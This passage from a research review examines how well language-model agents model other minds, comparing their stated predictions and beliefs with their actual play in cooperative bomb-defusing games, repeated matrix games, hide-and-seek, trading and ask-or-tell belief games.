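The researchers compared the language-model teams with three others. The first chose its actions at random. The second learned the game by reinforcement learning, playing repeatedly and adjusting itself to earn more reward. It trained for 45 million time steps with MAPPO, a standard method for teams. The researchers also gave it small extra rewards for using the right cutter and penalties for using the wrong one, because points for whole bombs come too rarely to learn from quickly. The third was run by a central planner, a single program that had all the information and assigned work to all three agents.

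| Team | Average score | Average rounds | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 38 | 30.0 | |
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with notes | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Trained team | 90 | 11.0 | |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | |

ChatGPT never finished the task. Its lead of five points over random play means little, since the random team's scores had a standard deviation of 14.7. GPT-4 defused every bomb, but without notes it used nearly all the time allowed. With notes it needed less than half as many rounds and came within about one round of the trained team. The researchers describe a fourth condition, ChatGPT with notes, but report no results, so the experiment doesn't show whether notes would have helped a weaker model.

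Li and colleagues identified two kinds of mistake that slowed the teams down. First, the models overlooked facts from early in a long prompt. They tried to move between unconnected rooms or use cutters they didn't have, although the rules at the top of the prompt covered both. Second, they invented facts about the game. An agent would look for a bomb the team had already defused, or announce the sequence of a bomb nobody had inspected. These false claims could spread through messages because teammates in other rooms couldn't check them.

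The notes could help with both because they repeated the map and the list of cutters shortly before the model had to choose, and they kept facts about the bombs that would otherwise have dropped out of the history. The share of invalid actions fell from 28.2% to 13.9%.

A rough calculation suggests that the drop in invalid actions was the smaller part of the gain. If each agent took one action per round, the GPT-4 team used about 85 turns without notes, about 24 of them invalid, and 37 with notes, 5 of them invalid. The notes therefore saved about 19 invalid turns and 29 valid but unnecessary ones. Examples of unnecessary turns are searching for a defused bomb and inspecting a bomb a second time. A better memory of the game would remove many of these, but so would better coordination, such as keeping two agents from walking to the same room, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

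The agents showed some signs of teamwork. In the teams with notes, Alpha took the lead without being asked and gave the others separate jobs. Agents also shared what they found, helped one another and settled conflicts over who should do what. Nobody had trained GPT-4 on this game, and the researchers attribute the teamwork to what it had learned from text, which is plausible because people write a lot about dividing up work. However, the evidence comes from reading selected transcripts, and the paper doesn't count how often each behaviour occurred or estimate how many rounds it saved.

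### Asking about beliefs during play

Each time an agent acted, the researchers asked it whether a particular teammate knew about the result. The questions covered a room's contents, a bomb's sequence, whether a bomb's state had changed and whether someone had just defused a phase. Besides first-order and second-order questions, the researchers asked introspection questions about what the agent itself knew.

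| Level | Example, put to Alpha | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | Do you know what is in Room 5? | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order | Does Charlie know what is in Room 5? | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | Does Charlie know that you know what is in Room 5? | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The right answer depended on how the game had gone, unlike in a Sally–Anne story, where the writer decides in advance who knows what. People with access to the full record of moves and messages marked the answers. They checked whether the teammate was in the room to see the result, whether the teammate had been there before, and whether anyone had sent a message about it. They discussed unclear cases together to keep the marking consistent.

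A good answer takes into account both where an agent is and where it has been. In one example, Alpha has entered Room 5, and Charlie, who was there earlier, is now in Room 6. The question is whether Charlie knows what Room 5 now contains. GPT-4 answered that Charlie did not know the current contents and had only the information from before leaving. ChatGPT ignored Charlie's earlier visit.

The percentages are harder to interpret than those from a story test because each team answered questions about its own game, and a slow game with many mistakes may produce harder questions. The researchers also don't report how often the right answer was yes. ChatGPT's 11.6% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that it kept giving one answer when the other was usually right. GPT-4 without notes did slightly better on second-order questions than on first-order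 ones, which would be odd if both sets had the same share of yes answers, because a second-order question adds a level of reasoning.

### A false message about Room 8

The agents had the most trouble when a false message led a teammate to a false belief. In one game, Alpha told the team it was moving to Room 8, but the game rejected the move because Alpha could not get there from where it was. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8.

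Alpha sent a false message without intending to deceive anyone, because an agent writes its action and its message in the same reply, before the game has checked whether the action is possible. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by some of the same researchers, includes a similar exchange. Alpha, in Room 3, chooses to move to Room 5 and tells the team that it is on its way to help Charlie with a bomb. The game returns a message that no hallway joins the two rooms.

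To answer the question about Room 8, Alpha has to keep several things apart:

- Alpha never reached Room 8, so it doesn't know what is there.
- Charlie has read that Alpha was going to Room 8. Judging by the message alone, Charlie would think that Alpha now knows what is there. That would be a false second-order belief.
- Charlie also gets a report of where everyone is. If Charlie compares it with the message, Charlie can tell that Alpha did not arrive and so does not know what is in the room.

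The best answer is therefore that Alpha doesn't know the contents, and that whether Charlie thinks Alpha knows them depends on whether Charlie checked Alpha's location. The human markers' reference answer goes through all these steps, but even it mistakenly switches from Room 8 to Room 5 halfway through.

GPT-4 with notes replied that Charlie was not explicitly aware of Alpha's knowledge, but might assume from the message that Alpha would eventually learn what was in the room. This reply is partly right about the effect of the message, but it overlooks that Alpha never arrived, and it treats Alpha's knowledge as a fact that Charlie might or might not have heard about. The question encourages the second mistake, because asking whether Charlie is aware "of the fact that you know" the contents presupposes that Alpha knows them. Alpha knows nothing about Room 8, so a correct answer has to reject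 that premise.

The same kind of reasoning was marked correct on another second-order question. Asked whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 5, GPT-4 with notes said yes, because Alpha had announced that it was going there to help with a bomb, and in that case Alpha had arrived. A model that always infers "I said I was going, so my teammate thinks I have been" will be right whenever its moves succeed, so a high average can hide its failure to check whether they did. The Room 8 question exposes this kind of shortcut, as Ullman's transparent bag does in the popcorn story, although it came up by accident. The researchers report only a few such cases and give no separate score for them.

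### Better memory or better theory of mind?

Li and colleagues conclude that the notes improved teamwork by cutting invalid actions and strengthening the agents' theory of mind. The experiment supports the claim that the notes helped the team, but gives much weaker support to the claim about theory of mind.

Each condition had only three trials. GPT-4 with notes averaged 12.3 rounds with a standard deviation of 2.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 17 rounds. The interval for GPT-4 without notes is about 22 to 35. The two ranges don't overlap, so three trials are enough to conclude that the notes made the team faster. They are too few to tell whether the team with notes was faster or slower than the trained team, whose average of 11.0 rounds is well inside the 7 to 17 range. The calculation also assumes that the trials were independent. The trained team and the planner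 each took the same number of rounds in every trial, which is surprising if the rooms and bombs changed between trials as the paper describes, so the trials may have been more alike than they should have been.

The notes recorded facts about the game, including teammates' locations and cutters, but not what the teammates knew. Locations and cutters are useful for predicting what a teammate can do. The researchers suggest adding teammates' knowledge to the notes as a next step, and later researchers have built methods that track it. In the version they tested, an agent with notes may simply have had a better memory than one without.

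Better memory could raise the belief scores too. To judge whether Charlie knows what is in Room 5, Alpha has to remember what it found there and whether anyone mentioned it. The gains from the notes fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by 17 points on introspection and 20 on first-order questions, but only 5 on second-order questions, where remembering the state of the game helps least.

Speed and belief accuracy rose together, perhaps because theory of mind made the team faster or because the notes improved both separately. Finishing sooner could also have improved belief accuracy. A two-round memory covers a sixth of a 12-round game but only a fourteenth of a 28-round game, so a faster team has less to forget by the time the later questions arrive. Connecting beliefs to actions would require checking individual turns, for example to see whether Alpha told Charlie about a bomb after correctly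 answering that Charlie didn't know about it. The paper doesn't report this, so its belief scores measure literal theory of mind, and the link to functional theory of mind remains a guess.

A better-controlled experiment would switch notes about the world and notes about teammates on and off separately. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) did almost this in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a city, whose health falls when supplies run short. Each team played with neither kind of note, with one, or with both. Notes about the other agents had inconsistent effects. GPT-4o did well in every condition, while weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and coordinated worse as a result. The comparison is imperfect because a logic program also checked the notes about the world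 for contradictions, so those notes offered more than memory. The results still give little reason to think that writing down beliefs about teammates reliably helps.

Memory remains a problem for much newer models. In *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026), three agents again defuse a bomb, but one cannot hear, one can only gesture and one cannot see. The researchers compared a team of GPT-5.6-Luna agents with a single copy of the model that could see the bomb, read the manual and cut the wires itself. Overall, the single agent solved 90% of the puzzles and the team solved 41%. But in one set of puzzles, a light flashes a sequence, and the early flashes drop out of the agents' history before the count is complete. On the standard version of these, the single agent and the team each solved 44%. The single agent had no teammates to misunderstand, so the missing history is the obvious explanation for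 its failures there.

Whether notes help also depends on what agents write in them. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) took away agents' notes in a harder team game and found that notes helped mainly when agents used them to plan. Gemini often planned several turns ahead in its notes and gained more from them than Gemma, which mostly wrote one-line summaries of things it would see again on the next turn. The bomb-defusing agents, by contrast, had a history of only two rounds, so most of what they wrote down was information they were about to lose.

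Sharing facts can speed up a team without any reasoning about beliefs. In the household simulation by Szlatincsán and colleagues, the robot and the human shared what they knew about objects whenever they met. This cut the time needed by up to 25%, although they shared nothing about their plans or intentions.

### The near-match with the trained team

The researchers find it notable that GPT-4 with notes came so close to the trained team without practising the game. The result shows that a general-purpose model can read the rules of an unfamiliar team game and play it about as fast as one particular trained team. GPT-4 probably wasn't repeating a solution from its training text, because the researchers designed the game themselves.

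The two teams had different help, though. GPT-4 got the rules in a few paragraphs of English, including what the cutters were for and who had which. The trained team had to discover all this through trial and error, which took up many of its 45 million steps. GPT-4's agents could also send each other messages in plain language, while the paper mentions no messages between the trained agents. But the trained agents shared an evaluator during training that could judge the whole team's situation.

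The notes also complicate the comparison, because people designed them for this game, with places to record bombs, colour sequences and cutters. GPT-4 with notes is therefore partly a specialist agent. The team without notes is closer to a generalist, and it took 28.3 rounds. But that probably understates what GPT-4's general knowledge could do, because the experiment limited its memory to two rounds.

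How close the language models come to a trained team also depends on which trained team is used. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues ran the same bomb game with a newer GPT-4, again with notes, and a different trained team that had practised for 10 million steps. Over 24 games per condition, the GPT-4 team averaged 15.9 steps and the trained team 22.0. GPT-4 looks clearly better here, mostly because this trained team is slower than the one in the original study. In a simpler game, in which the agents have to find a stationary target on a grid, the trained team was faster, averaging 4.3 steps to GPT-4's 6.8. The trained team in the original study took 11.0 rounds, nearly twice the planner's 6.0, so the bomb game can be played better than that team played it.

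Neither team's speed is much evidence about theory of mind, because agents can play the game well without it. There is no penalty for sending messages, and they reach everyone. An agent that announces every bomb it finds and every wire it cuts will keep its teammates informed without considering what they already know. The robot in the dinner scene can't do this because it can't send messages.

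## Predicting a partner's move and choosing the best reply

In a simple repeated game with no messages, a researcher who knows how the partner plays can work out the best move in every round. Riemer and colleagues used such games to measure separately how well a model predicts its partner's moves and how well it plays against that partner. Some models predicted their partner's next move almost perfectly but chose their own moves little better than at random.

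### Three measures

Suppose a game lasts *T* rounds. Let *a*<sub>*t*</sub> be the partner's action in round *t* and *â*<sub>*t*</sub> the model's prediction of it. The loss for literal theory of mind is

*L*<sub>literal</sub> = *D*(*φ*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*T*</sub>), *φ*(*â*<sub>1</sub>, …, *â*<sub>*T*</sub>))

where *D* measures the distance between two things and *φ* turns the actions into whatever the tester wants to compare. It could turn them into the goals or beliefs behind them, so the definition also covers story tests. In the experiments, *φ* leaves the actions as they are and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

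The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the reward the best possible policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned:

Δ<sub>functional</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*r*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>best</sup> − *r*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's reward in round *t*, *r*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>best</sup> is the reward of the best policy against the same partner, and the sum runs over all *T* rounds. A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the history so far. Dividing by *T* gives the regret per round.

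An agent can have high regret because it predicts badly or because it ignores good predictions. To separate the two, Riemer and colleagues calculate a third quantity:

Δ<sub>ToM</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*r*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>best</sup> − *r*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>pred</sup>)

where *r*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>pred</sup> is what a rational player would earn by trusting the model's prediction and choosing the best reply to it. If Δ<sub>ToM</sub> is small and Δ<sub>functional</sub> is large, the model could predict well enough to play well but did not play accordingly.

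### A partner who always plays Rock

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who plays Rock for 100 rounds, always playing Paper is the best policy and earns 1 point a round. A player who chooses at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points a round, a regret of 1.0 per round relative to the best policy.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock, and a rational player chooses the best reply to a prediction of that move. If the prediction is Rock, the player chooses Paper and wins, so it has no regret. If the prediction is Scissors, it plays Rock and ties, scoring 1 point less than a win. If the prediction is Paper, it plays Scissors and loses, scoring 2 points less. A wrong prediction therefore lowers the score by 1.5 points on average if both errors are equally common.

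Meta's LLAMA-2 70B, from 2023, predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time. Choosing the best reply to each prediction would have given it a regret of about 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, almost the same as random play.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| LLAMA-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
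| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

The partner in these tests always repeated one move, which the researchers picked at random. The table-based learner is a small program that isn't given the rules. It records how well each action has scored after each combination of previous moves, and it starts with high values for untried actions so that it will try them all. Over 100 rounds it gives up about 8 points, roughly the number lost to this exploration.

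The format of the prediction test favours the models. The prompt describes the earlier rounds in nearly identical sentences and ends with an unfinished sentence about the current one, and the researchers check which move the model assigns the highest probability as the next word. A model can get this right by continuing the repetitive text. When the researchers asked Mixtral for the same prediction as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. The near-perfect scores therefore probably overstate the information the model could use when choosing a move, but this doesn't fully explain the gap between its predictions and its choices. With the question format, Mixtral's regret was 0.881, and choosing the best reply to even its less accurate predictions would have reduced it to 0.606.

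### Games with shared and mixed interests

Riemer and colleagues added two games to check whether the models had played badly only because they were reluctant to compete. In one, the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each has a different favourite. The model earns 10 points and its partner 7 if both choose the model's favourite, the reverse if both choose the partner's, and neither earns anything if they choose differently. Against partners who always chose the same option, Mixtral predicted 97.3% of moves correctly. Its regret was 2.055 per round, but choosing the best reply to its predictions would have reduced it to 0.216. Random play would have a regret of 4.25, so Mixtral had adapted to some extent.

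In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 10 and the other player earns nothing. When the partner always makes the same move, the game is a poor test of whether a player can predict that move, because defecting earns more points whatever the partner does.

Riemer and colleagues propose checking for this problem by taking the best policy against one partner, pairing it with another partner, and measuring the resulting regret. With single-move partners, this regret is 1.0 per round in Rock, Paper, Scissors and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of the reported regrets are also hard to reconcile with the printed payoffs. A rational player would always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the third measure should be zero, but the paper gives 0.098 for Mixtral. The other two games provide firmer evidence.

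### Asking for the prediction first

The games and the basic prompt come from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, preprint 2023, journal version 2025). In that study, GPT-4 played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so it matched its partner in half the rounds and averaged 5 points per round. Following the alternation would have earned an average of 8.5.

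GPT-4 had noticed the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when they presented the same game as one between two other players. van Duijn and colleagues relate this result to a more general "knowing-doing gap" in language models.

Akata and colleagues then changed the prompt so that GPT-4 predicted its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this change, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 and matched its partner in eight rounds out of ten. They also had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without this prompt. With this prompt, people and GPT-4 coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes, and the people earned more.

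Their Prisoner's Dilemma results show why a researcher should calculate the best reply before calling a move a mistake. After a partner defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. Its refusal to cooperate is therefore not enough to show that it misunderstood the partner. GPT-4 did return to cooperation when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

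Predicting first did not work as well for the open models that Riemer and colleagues tested. In one condition, Mixtral's prompt included its own prediction, which was right 92% of the time. Choosing the best reply to that prediction would have given a regret of 0.119 in Rock, Paper, Scissors, but Mixtral's regret was 0.643. For LLAMA-3 70B, a 2024 model, predicting first reduced regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors from 0.444 to 0.256 but raised it in the Battle of the Sexes from 1.391 to 1.613.

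Other prompts also had uneven effects. Prompting LLAMA-3 to reason step by step halved its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors but nearly doubled it in the Battle of the Sexes. Having the model write down lessons from earlier rounds helped in neither game. Three worked examples of good reasoning reduced regret to 0.121 in Rock, Paper, Scissors and 0.526 in the Battle of the Sexes, the lowest of these prompts in both games. However, the examples were written for each game, so they came close to telling the model how to play.

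### Telling the model what the partner will do

In the oracle condition, the prompt states the move the partner is about to make, so the model doesn't have to predict it. Riemer and colleagues tried several versions with LLAMA-3. They called the options J, F and B so that the model couldn't rely on knowing that paper beats rock.

| What the prompt contains | Regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors | Regret in Battle of the Sexes |
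|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.444 | 1.391 |
| Payoffs, history and the partner's next move | 0.238 | 1.343 |
| The same, with an instruction to maximise points | 0.153 | 0.785 |
| The same instruction and next move, without the history | 1.275 | 2.060 |
| The same instruction and next move, without the payoffs | 0.103 | 0.883 |
| (Table-based learner) | 0.083 | 0.211 |

The learner did better than LLAMA-3 in every version, even though it had to discover the payoffs itself and was not told the partner's next move.

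LLAMA-3's remaining mistakes came from trouble finding the best reply, since the prompt already contained the prediction of the partner's move. It did worse than a random player at Rock, Paper, Scissors when given the payoffs and the partner's next move but no history. With the history but no payoffs, it came close to the learner, presumably by repeating replies that had won before.

Riemer and colleagues blame the difficulty of reasoning over long prompts. This explanation fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, where shortening the prompt by removing the history cut regret from 0.767 to 0.206, but not the other two games, where the same change made play much worse.

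The oracle results make regret harder to use as a measure of theory of mind. A model that predicts its partner's move perfectly can still have high regret if it misreads the payoff table. To attribute regret to poor theory of mind, an experimenter has to show that the model plays well when it is told the partner's move.

### A reasoning model that played better than it predicted

A reasoning model with 32 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (that is, trained on the larger model's output), played best against single-move partners. Riemer and colleagues also paired it with partners that play in the style of tit-for-tat. In the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, these partners copy the model's previous move. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, they play the move that would have beaten it.

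| Game and partner | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, single move | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors, tit-for-tat | 38.6% | 0.921 | 0.906 | 0.224 |
| Battle of the Sexes, single move | 97.2% | 0.233 | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| Battle of the Sexes, tit-for-tat | 94.5% | 0.466 | 0.045 | 0.468 |

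To beat the reacting partner at Rock, Paper, Scissors, a player has to predict how the partner will respond to its last move. If it has just played Rock, the partner will play Paper, so it should play Scissors. The partner will then play Rock, so the player should play Paper next. The model barely did better than chance. It also failed against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although the regret the paper reports there is higher than the printed payoffs allow. The model did well against tit-for-tat in the Battle of the Sexes, but this required much less insight. A player can do well there by always choosing its favourite option, because the partner copies it.

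Against partners that always played the same move in Rock, Paper, Scissors, the model did far better than it would have by acting on its predictions. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and ask whether training for reasoning reduces a model's ability to predict. Another possibility is that the model didn't use the prediction they scored when choosing its move, since they asked for it in a separate prompt. Either way, a low score for literal theory of mind can be as misleading as a high one about how well an agent plays.

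Different option names also complicate the comparison with LLAMA-3. The DeepSeek model played with the usual names, such as "rock" and "paper", while LLAMA-3's options in the oracle tests were J, F and B.

### Familiar names for the actions

Names matter because they connect the game to a model's training data. Riemer and colleagues tested two 2024 models, LLAMA-3 and Mistral Large 2, with four kinds of name: the usual ones, neutral letters, the same letters repeated 20 times to lengthen the prompt, and nonsense words.

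The usual names, such as "cooperate" and "defect", often lowered regret in the early rounds but did harm as the game went on. Mistral Large 2 showed this pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner. This is probably because the names suggest a sensible opening before the model has any history to use, then keep influencing its choices after the history has begun to favour something else. With most combinations of game, partner and names, the models had not settled on the best policy even after 100 rounds.

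General knowledge from text can therefore help an agent with a new partner even if the agent doesn't learn to adapt. A ten-round test would mostly measure this early benefit. Over 100 rounds, a program with no general knowledge usually overtook the language models.

### Is regret the right thing to measure?

Riemer and colleagues call theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" in their paper's title because most measure only prediction. They also answer several objections to this position.

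One defence of the models comes from game theory. Playing Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often is the game's Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. No opponent can beat it on average, so a model that plays this way might be playing correctly. Riemer and colleagues accept this goal for closed systems in which every player is an AI. Against people and imperfect programs, it misses gains, such as the point per round a model could win from a partner who always plays Rock. They concede that people won't want an adversary to exploit their habits, but argue that this gives developers more reason to measure how well a model can do so. The equilibrium defence is also weaker for the Battle of the Sexes, where both players gain from matching and Mixtral still gave up 2 points a round.

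Another objection is that prediction is enough when a person makes the decision, as when an analyst asks a model what a competitor will do. Riemer and colleagues agree, as long as nobody takes good predictions as a sign that the model is ready to act by itself. Some critics also point out that fine-tuning would easily fix the models' play in these games. The reply is that most companies do not retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt from the history in its prompt.

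A critic could object to calling existing tests "broken" on the grounds that they measure one part of theory of mind and regret measures another. Riemer and colleagues defend the word because a high score could persuade someone to give a model control that it isn't ready for, and their evidence supports that warning. But a lookup table has the best functional theory of mind in most of their comparisons, so low regret shows that an agent adapted but is weak evidence that it worked out anything about a mind. They accept this, since they deliberately define functional theory of mind without regard to how an agent arrives at its actions.

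### Results from 2026

All the language models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and the gap was already shrinking. When asked to predict the other player's move first, Mistral Large 2 had a regret of only 0.126 in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Progress was uneven in coordination games. *FAIRGAME* (2025) reports that agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly in a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while agents using Llama 3.1 405B mostly did not coordinate.

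*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested newer models in a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker earns a point for choosing the hider's place and loses one otherwise, and the hider's points are the reverse. The main opponents are programs that learn about the player at different depths. The simplest estimates how often the player chooses each place. The next assumes that the player is estimating its habits in the same way, and a third reasons one level deeper. Because these programs store their beliefs as numbers, the researchers know exactly what the opponent expects the player to do and how likely the opponent is to choose each place.

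OpenAI's GPT-5.4 struggled to infer these beliefs from the history. Its estimates of what the opponent expected were typically off by about 16 percentage points, while answering 50% every time would have been off by about 11. When the researchers replaced its estimates with the opponent's true beliefs, its choices on the same 54 decisions matched the best reply 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%, and its expected regret fell by 0.19 points per decision. Beliefs shuffled between decisions gave worse results than the correct ones, so the improvement depended on the beliefs' content.

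GPT-5.4 could therefore use correct information about its opponent much better than it could infer it, whereas LLAMA-3 had often failed to use even the partner's exact next move. However, the two tests used different games as well as different models, and hide-and-seek has only two options and a simpler payoff rule. Supplying the opponent's belief also makes the decision easy. An opponent who expects the player to choose left will hide on the right or search on the left, depending on its role, and the player should choose right in either case. A model could get nearly every decision correct by doing the opposite of what the opponent expects, without working out what the opponent will do.

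Asking a model to predict its opponent's move first still has mixed effects. When GPT-5.4, with its reasoning setting off, had to write out a prediction and a best reply before moving, it gained 9 points per 50-round match as hider against the deepest of the three opponents. As seeker it gained 1.7, which could be chance. The older Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider with the same kind of prompt against a simple program that repeats a winning move and changes after a loss, though other differences between the runs may have contributed.

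Xie and colleagues also found that a model can play well without predicting well. They trained the small Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves, and its scores improved in both roles, but its forecasts of the opponent's moves remained less accurate than always answering 50%. This can happen because the best move is the same whether the forecast is 51% or 99%. Scores and even forecasts therefore don't establish what the model has worked out about its opponent, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play (2026)* examines the model's internal activity to find out.

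### Comparing stated beliefs with trades

The hide-and-seek opponents are programs with known beliefs. *TradeCraft*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, instead compares what two language-model players say they value with the trades they make. Each player holds a set of items and has a secret target to craft using recipes from the video game Minecraft. Both players can see each other's items. On each turn, one player proposes a trade, the other accepts or rejects it, and then both may craft. The first to craft their target wins.

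Before each proposal or decision, the models score every item from 0 to 10, in up to three ways:

- *V*<sub>0</sub>: how useful the item is for the player's own target.
- *V*<sub>1</sub>: how useful the player thinks it is for the opponent's target.
- *V*<sub>2</sub>: how useful the player thinks the opponent believes it is for the player's own target.

The models were not told how to use these scores in trading. Each model played 20 tasks with *V*<sub>0</sub> only, 20 with the first two scores and 20 with all three, always against a copy of itself that reported only *V*<sub>0</sub>.

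Comparing one player's *V*<sub>1</sub> with the other's *V*<sub>0</sub> tests literal theory of mind. GPT-4o's estimates were much further off than those of the newer models, and GPT-5's were the closest. Estimates tended to improve over the turns, as the models saw more of what their opponents offered and refused.

The researchers compared the total *V*<sub>0</sub> of the items a player offered with the total for those it asked for. Reporting beliefs about the opponent led GPT-4o and o3 to offer less in return for what they wanted, while o4-mini and GPT-5 made more even offers. The scores also helped predict whether a player would accept a trade. For GPT-5, a formula using only *V*<sub>0</sub> had a predictive score of 0.74 out of 1. Adding *V*<sub>1</sub> raised this to 0.92, but adding *V*<sub>2</sub> lowered it to 0.85.

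These results suggest that the models' stated beliefs are somewhat related to their choices. But the formulas with more scores also have more adjustable parts, and each is based on only 20 games. Writing down the beliefs evidently changed how the models traded, so the reports are partly an intervention as well as a measurement. The researchers also do not connect the scores to winning. In a race to finish first, an even trade may be a mistake if it gives the opponent the last item they need, so fairer offers alone do not show better functional theory of mind.

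## Games in which the right action depends on what others believe

Two experiments from 2026 are harder to solve with shortcuts than the hide-and-seek game. The researchers control what every character sees, and the right action depends on what a character believes. In one, the model decides whether to share information, and in the other, it moves people and objects until the characters hold a given set of beliefs.

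### Ask, tell or pass

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, describes a text game between two teams of two. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are their opponents. The game takes place around a room with a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. Nobody can see into the containers, but anyone in the room notices everything that happens there. A player outside the room learns only who enters and leaves. At the end of each scenario, the game announces which player will have to name the contents of which container. A right answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model takes one action:

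- Ask any player what a container holds, which costs half a point.
- Tell any player what a container holds, which also costs half a point.
- Pass, which is free.

In one scenario, all four players are in the room. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. The game is going to ask B what is in the bag. The model can find the right action in three steps:

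1. The bag now holds a ball.
2. B saw the apple go in and missed the swap, so B will answer "apple" and score nothing.
3. If the model tells B about the ball, B will score a point. After the half-point cost, the team is half a point better off than if the model passes.

If D had left the bag alone, B would have answered correctly without help, and telling B would have cut the team's gain from one point to half a point. The bomb-defusing agents could announce everything they found because messages carried no penalty. Here a message reduces the team's gain, so the model has to consider what B already believes.

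The scenarios make up four tasks, each of which contrasts two kinds of situation:

| Task | Who answers | When to pass | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate Knowledge | B | B stayed in the room | B left and missed a change: tell B |
| True vs False Belief | B | B left but is still right | B left and is now wrong: tell B |
| Self Knowledge | The model | The model stayed in the room | The model left while others stayed: ask B |
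| Teammate vs Opponent | Any of them | Only an opponent could give or use the information | B could give or use it: ask or tell B |

Ackerman balanced the tasks so that a player who always chooses the same one of the two plausible actions scores 50%. Each model saw ten versions of each of the 26 scenarios, with different objects and containers. The 28 models came from seven providers and dated from May 2024 onwards.

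Ten people also played, seeing each scenario once, and did well on all four tasks. Ackerman recruited them from Slack channels about AI alignment and suspects that they were more intelligent and attentive than most people. Ackerman uses their scores only to show that the tasks are clear enough for a person to do. The sample is too small and selective to establish how well people in general would play.

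### Other players' ignorance and the model's own

Ackerman tested the models with and without written reasoning before they acted. Ackerman reports that without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 performed at chance on all four tasks. Newer models matched people on the tasks about other players, but no model was clearly above chance on Self Knowledge. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks, and even older models did well on the tasks about other players.

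The scores of seven models that Ackerman later used in control experiments give a less tidy picture. These are their results without written reasoning:

| Model | Teammate Knowledge | True vs False Belief | Self Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 60% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 57% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 63% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 60% | 50% |
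| DeepSeek V3.1 | 83% | 58% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 53% | 50% |

A model's age did not fully predict whether it succeeded. GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5, scored 90% on Teammate Knowledge, and only GPT-5.2-chat did well on both tasks about a teammate's beliefs.

A simple rule, telling B something whenever B has left the room, could explain the difference between the first two columns. A model that followed it would score 100% on Teammate Knowledge, where B needs help exactly when B has left. It would score 50% on True vs False Belief, where B has left in every scenario but is sometimes still right. Six of the seven models come fairly close to this pattern. Ackerman also found that models without written reasoning tended to tell the answering player the contents by reflex, even when that player already knew them or was an opponent.

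The models could nevertheless say what B believed. When Ackerman gave six of them the scenarios in which B was wrong and asked what B thought the container held, they were right 99.7% of the time. In another control, the prompt replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and the seven models' average score on True vs False Belief rose from 64% to 97%. The models could report B's belief when asked and act on it when the prompt supplied it, but they often failed to infer the belief and act on it unprompted. GPT-4 had the same trouble in Thinking for Doing. The list gave little consistent help to most of the seven weakest models still available, so some models also lack the skill of choosing an action from known beliefs.

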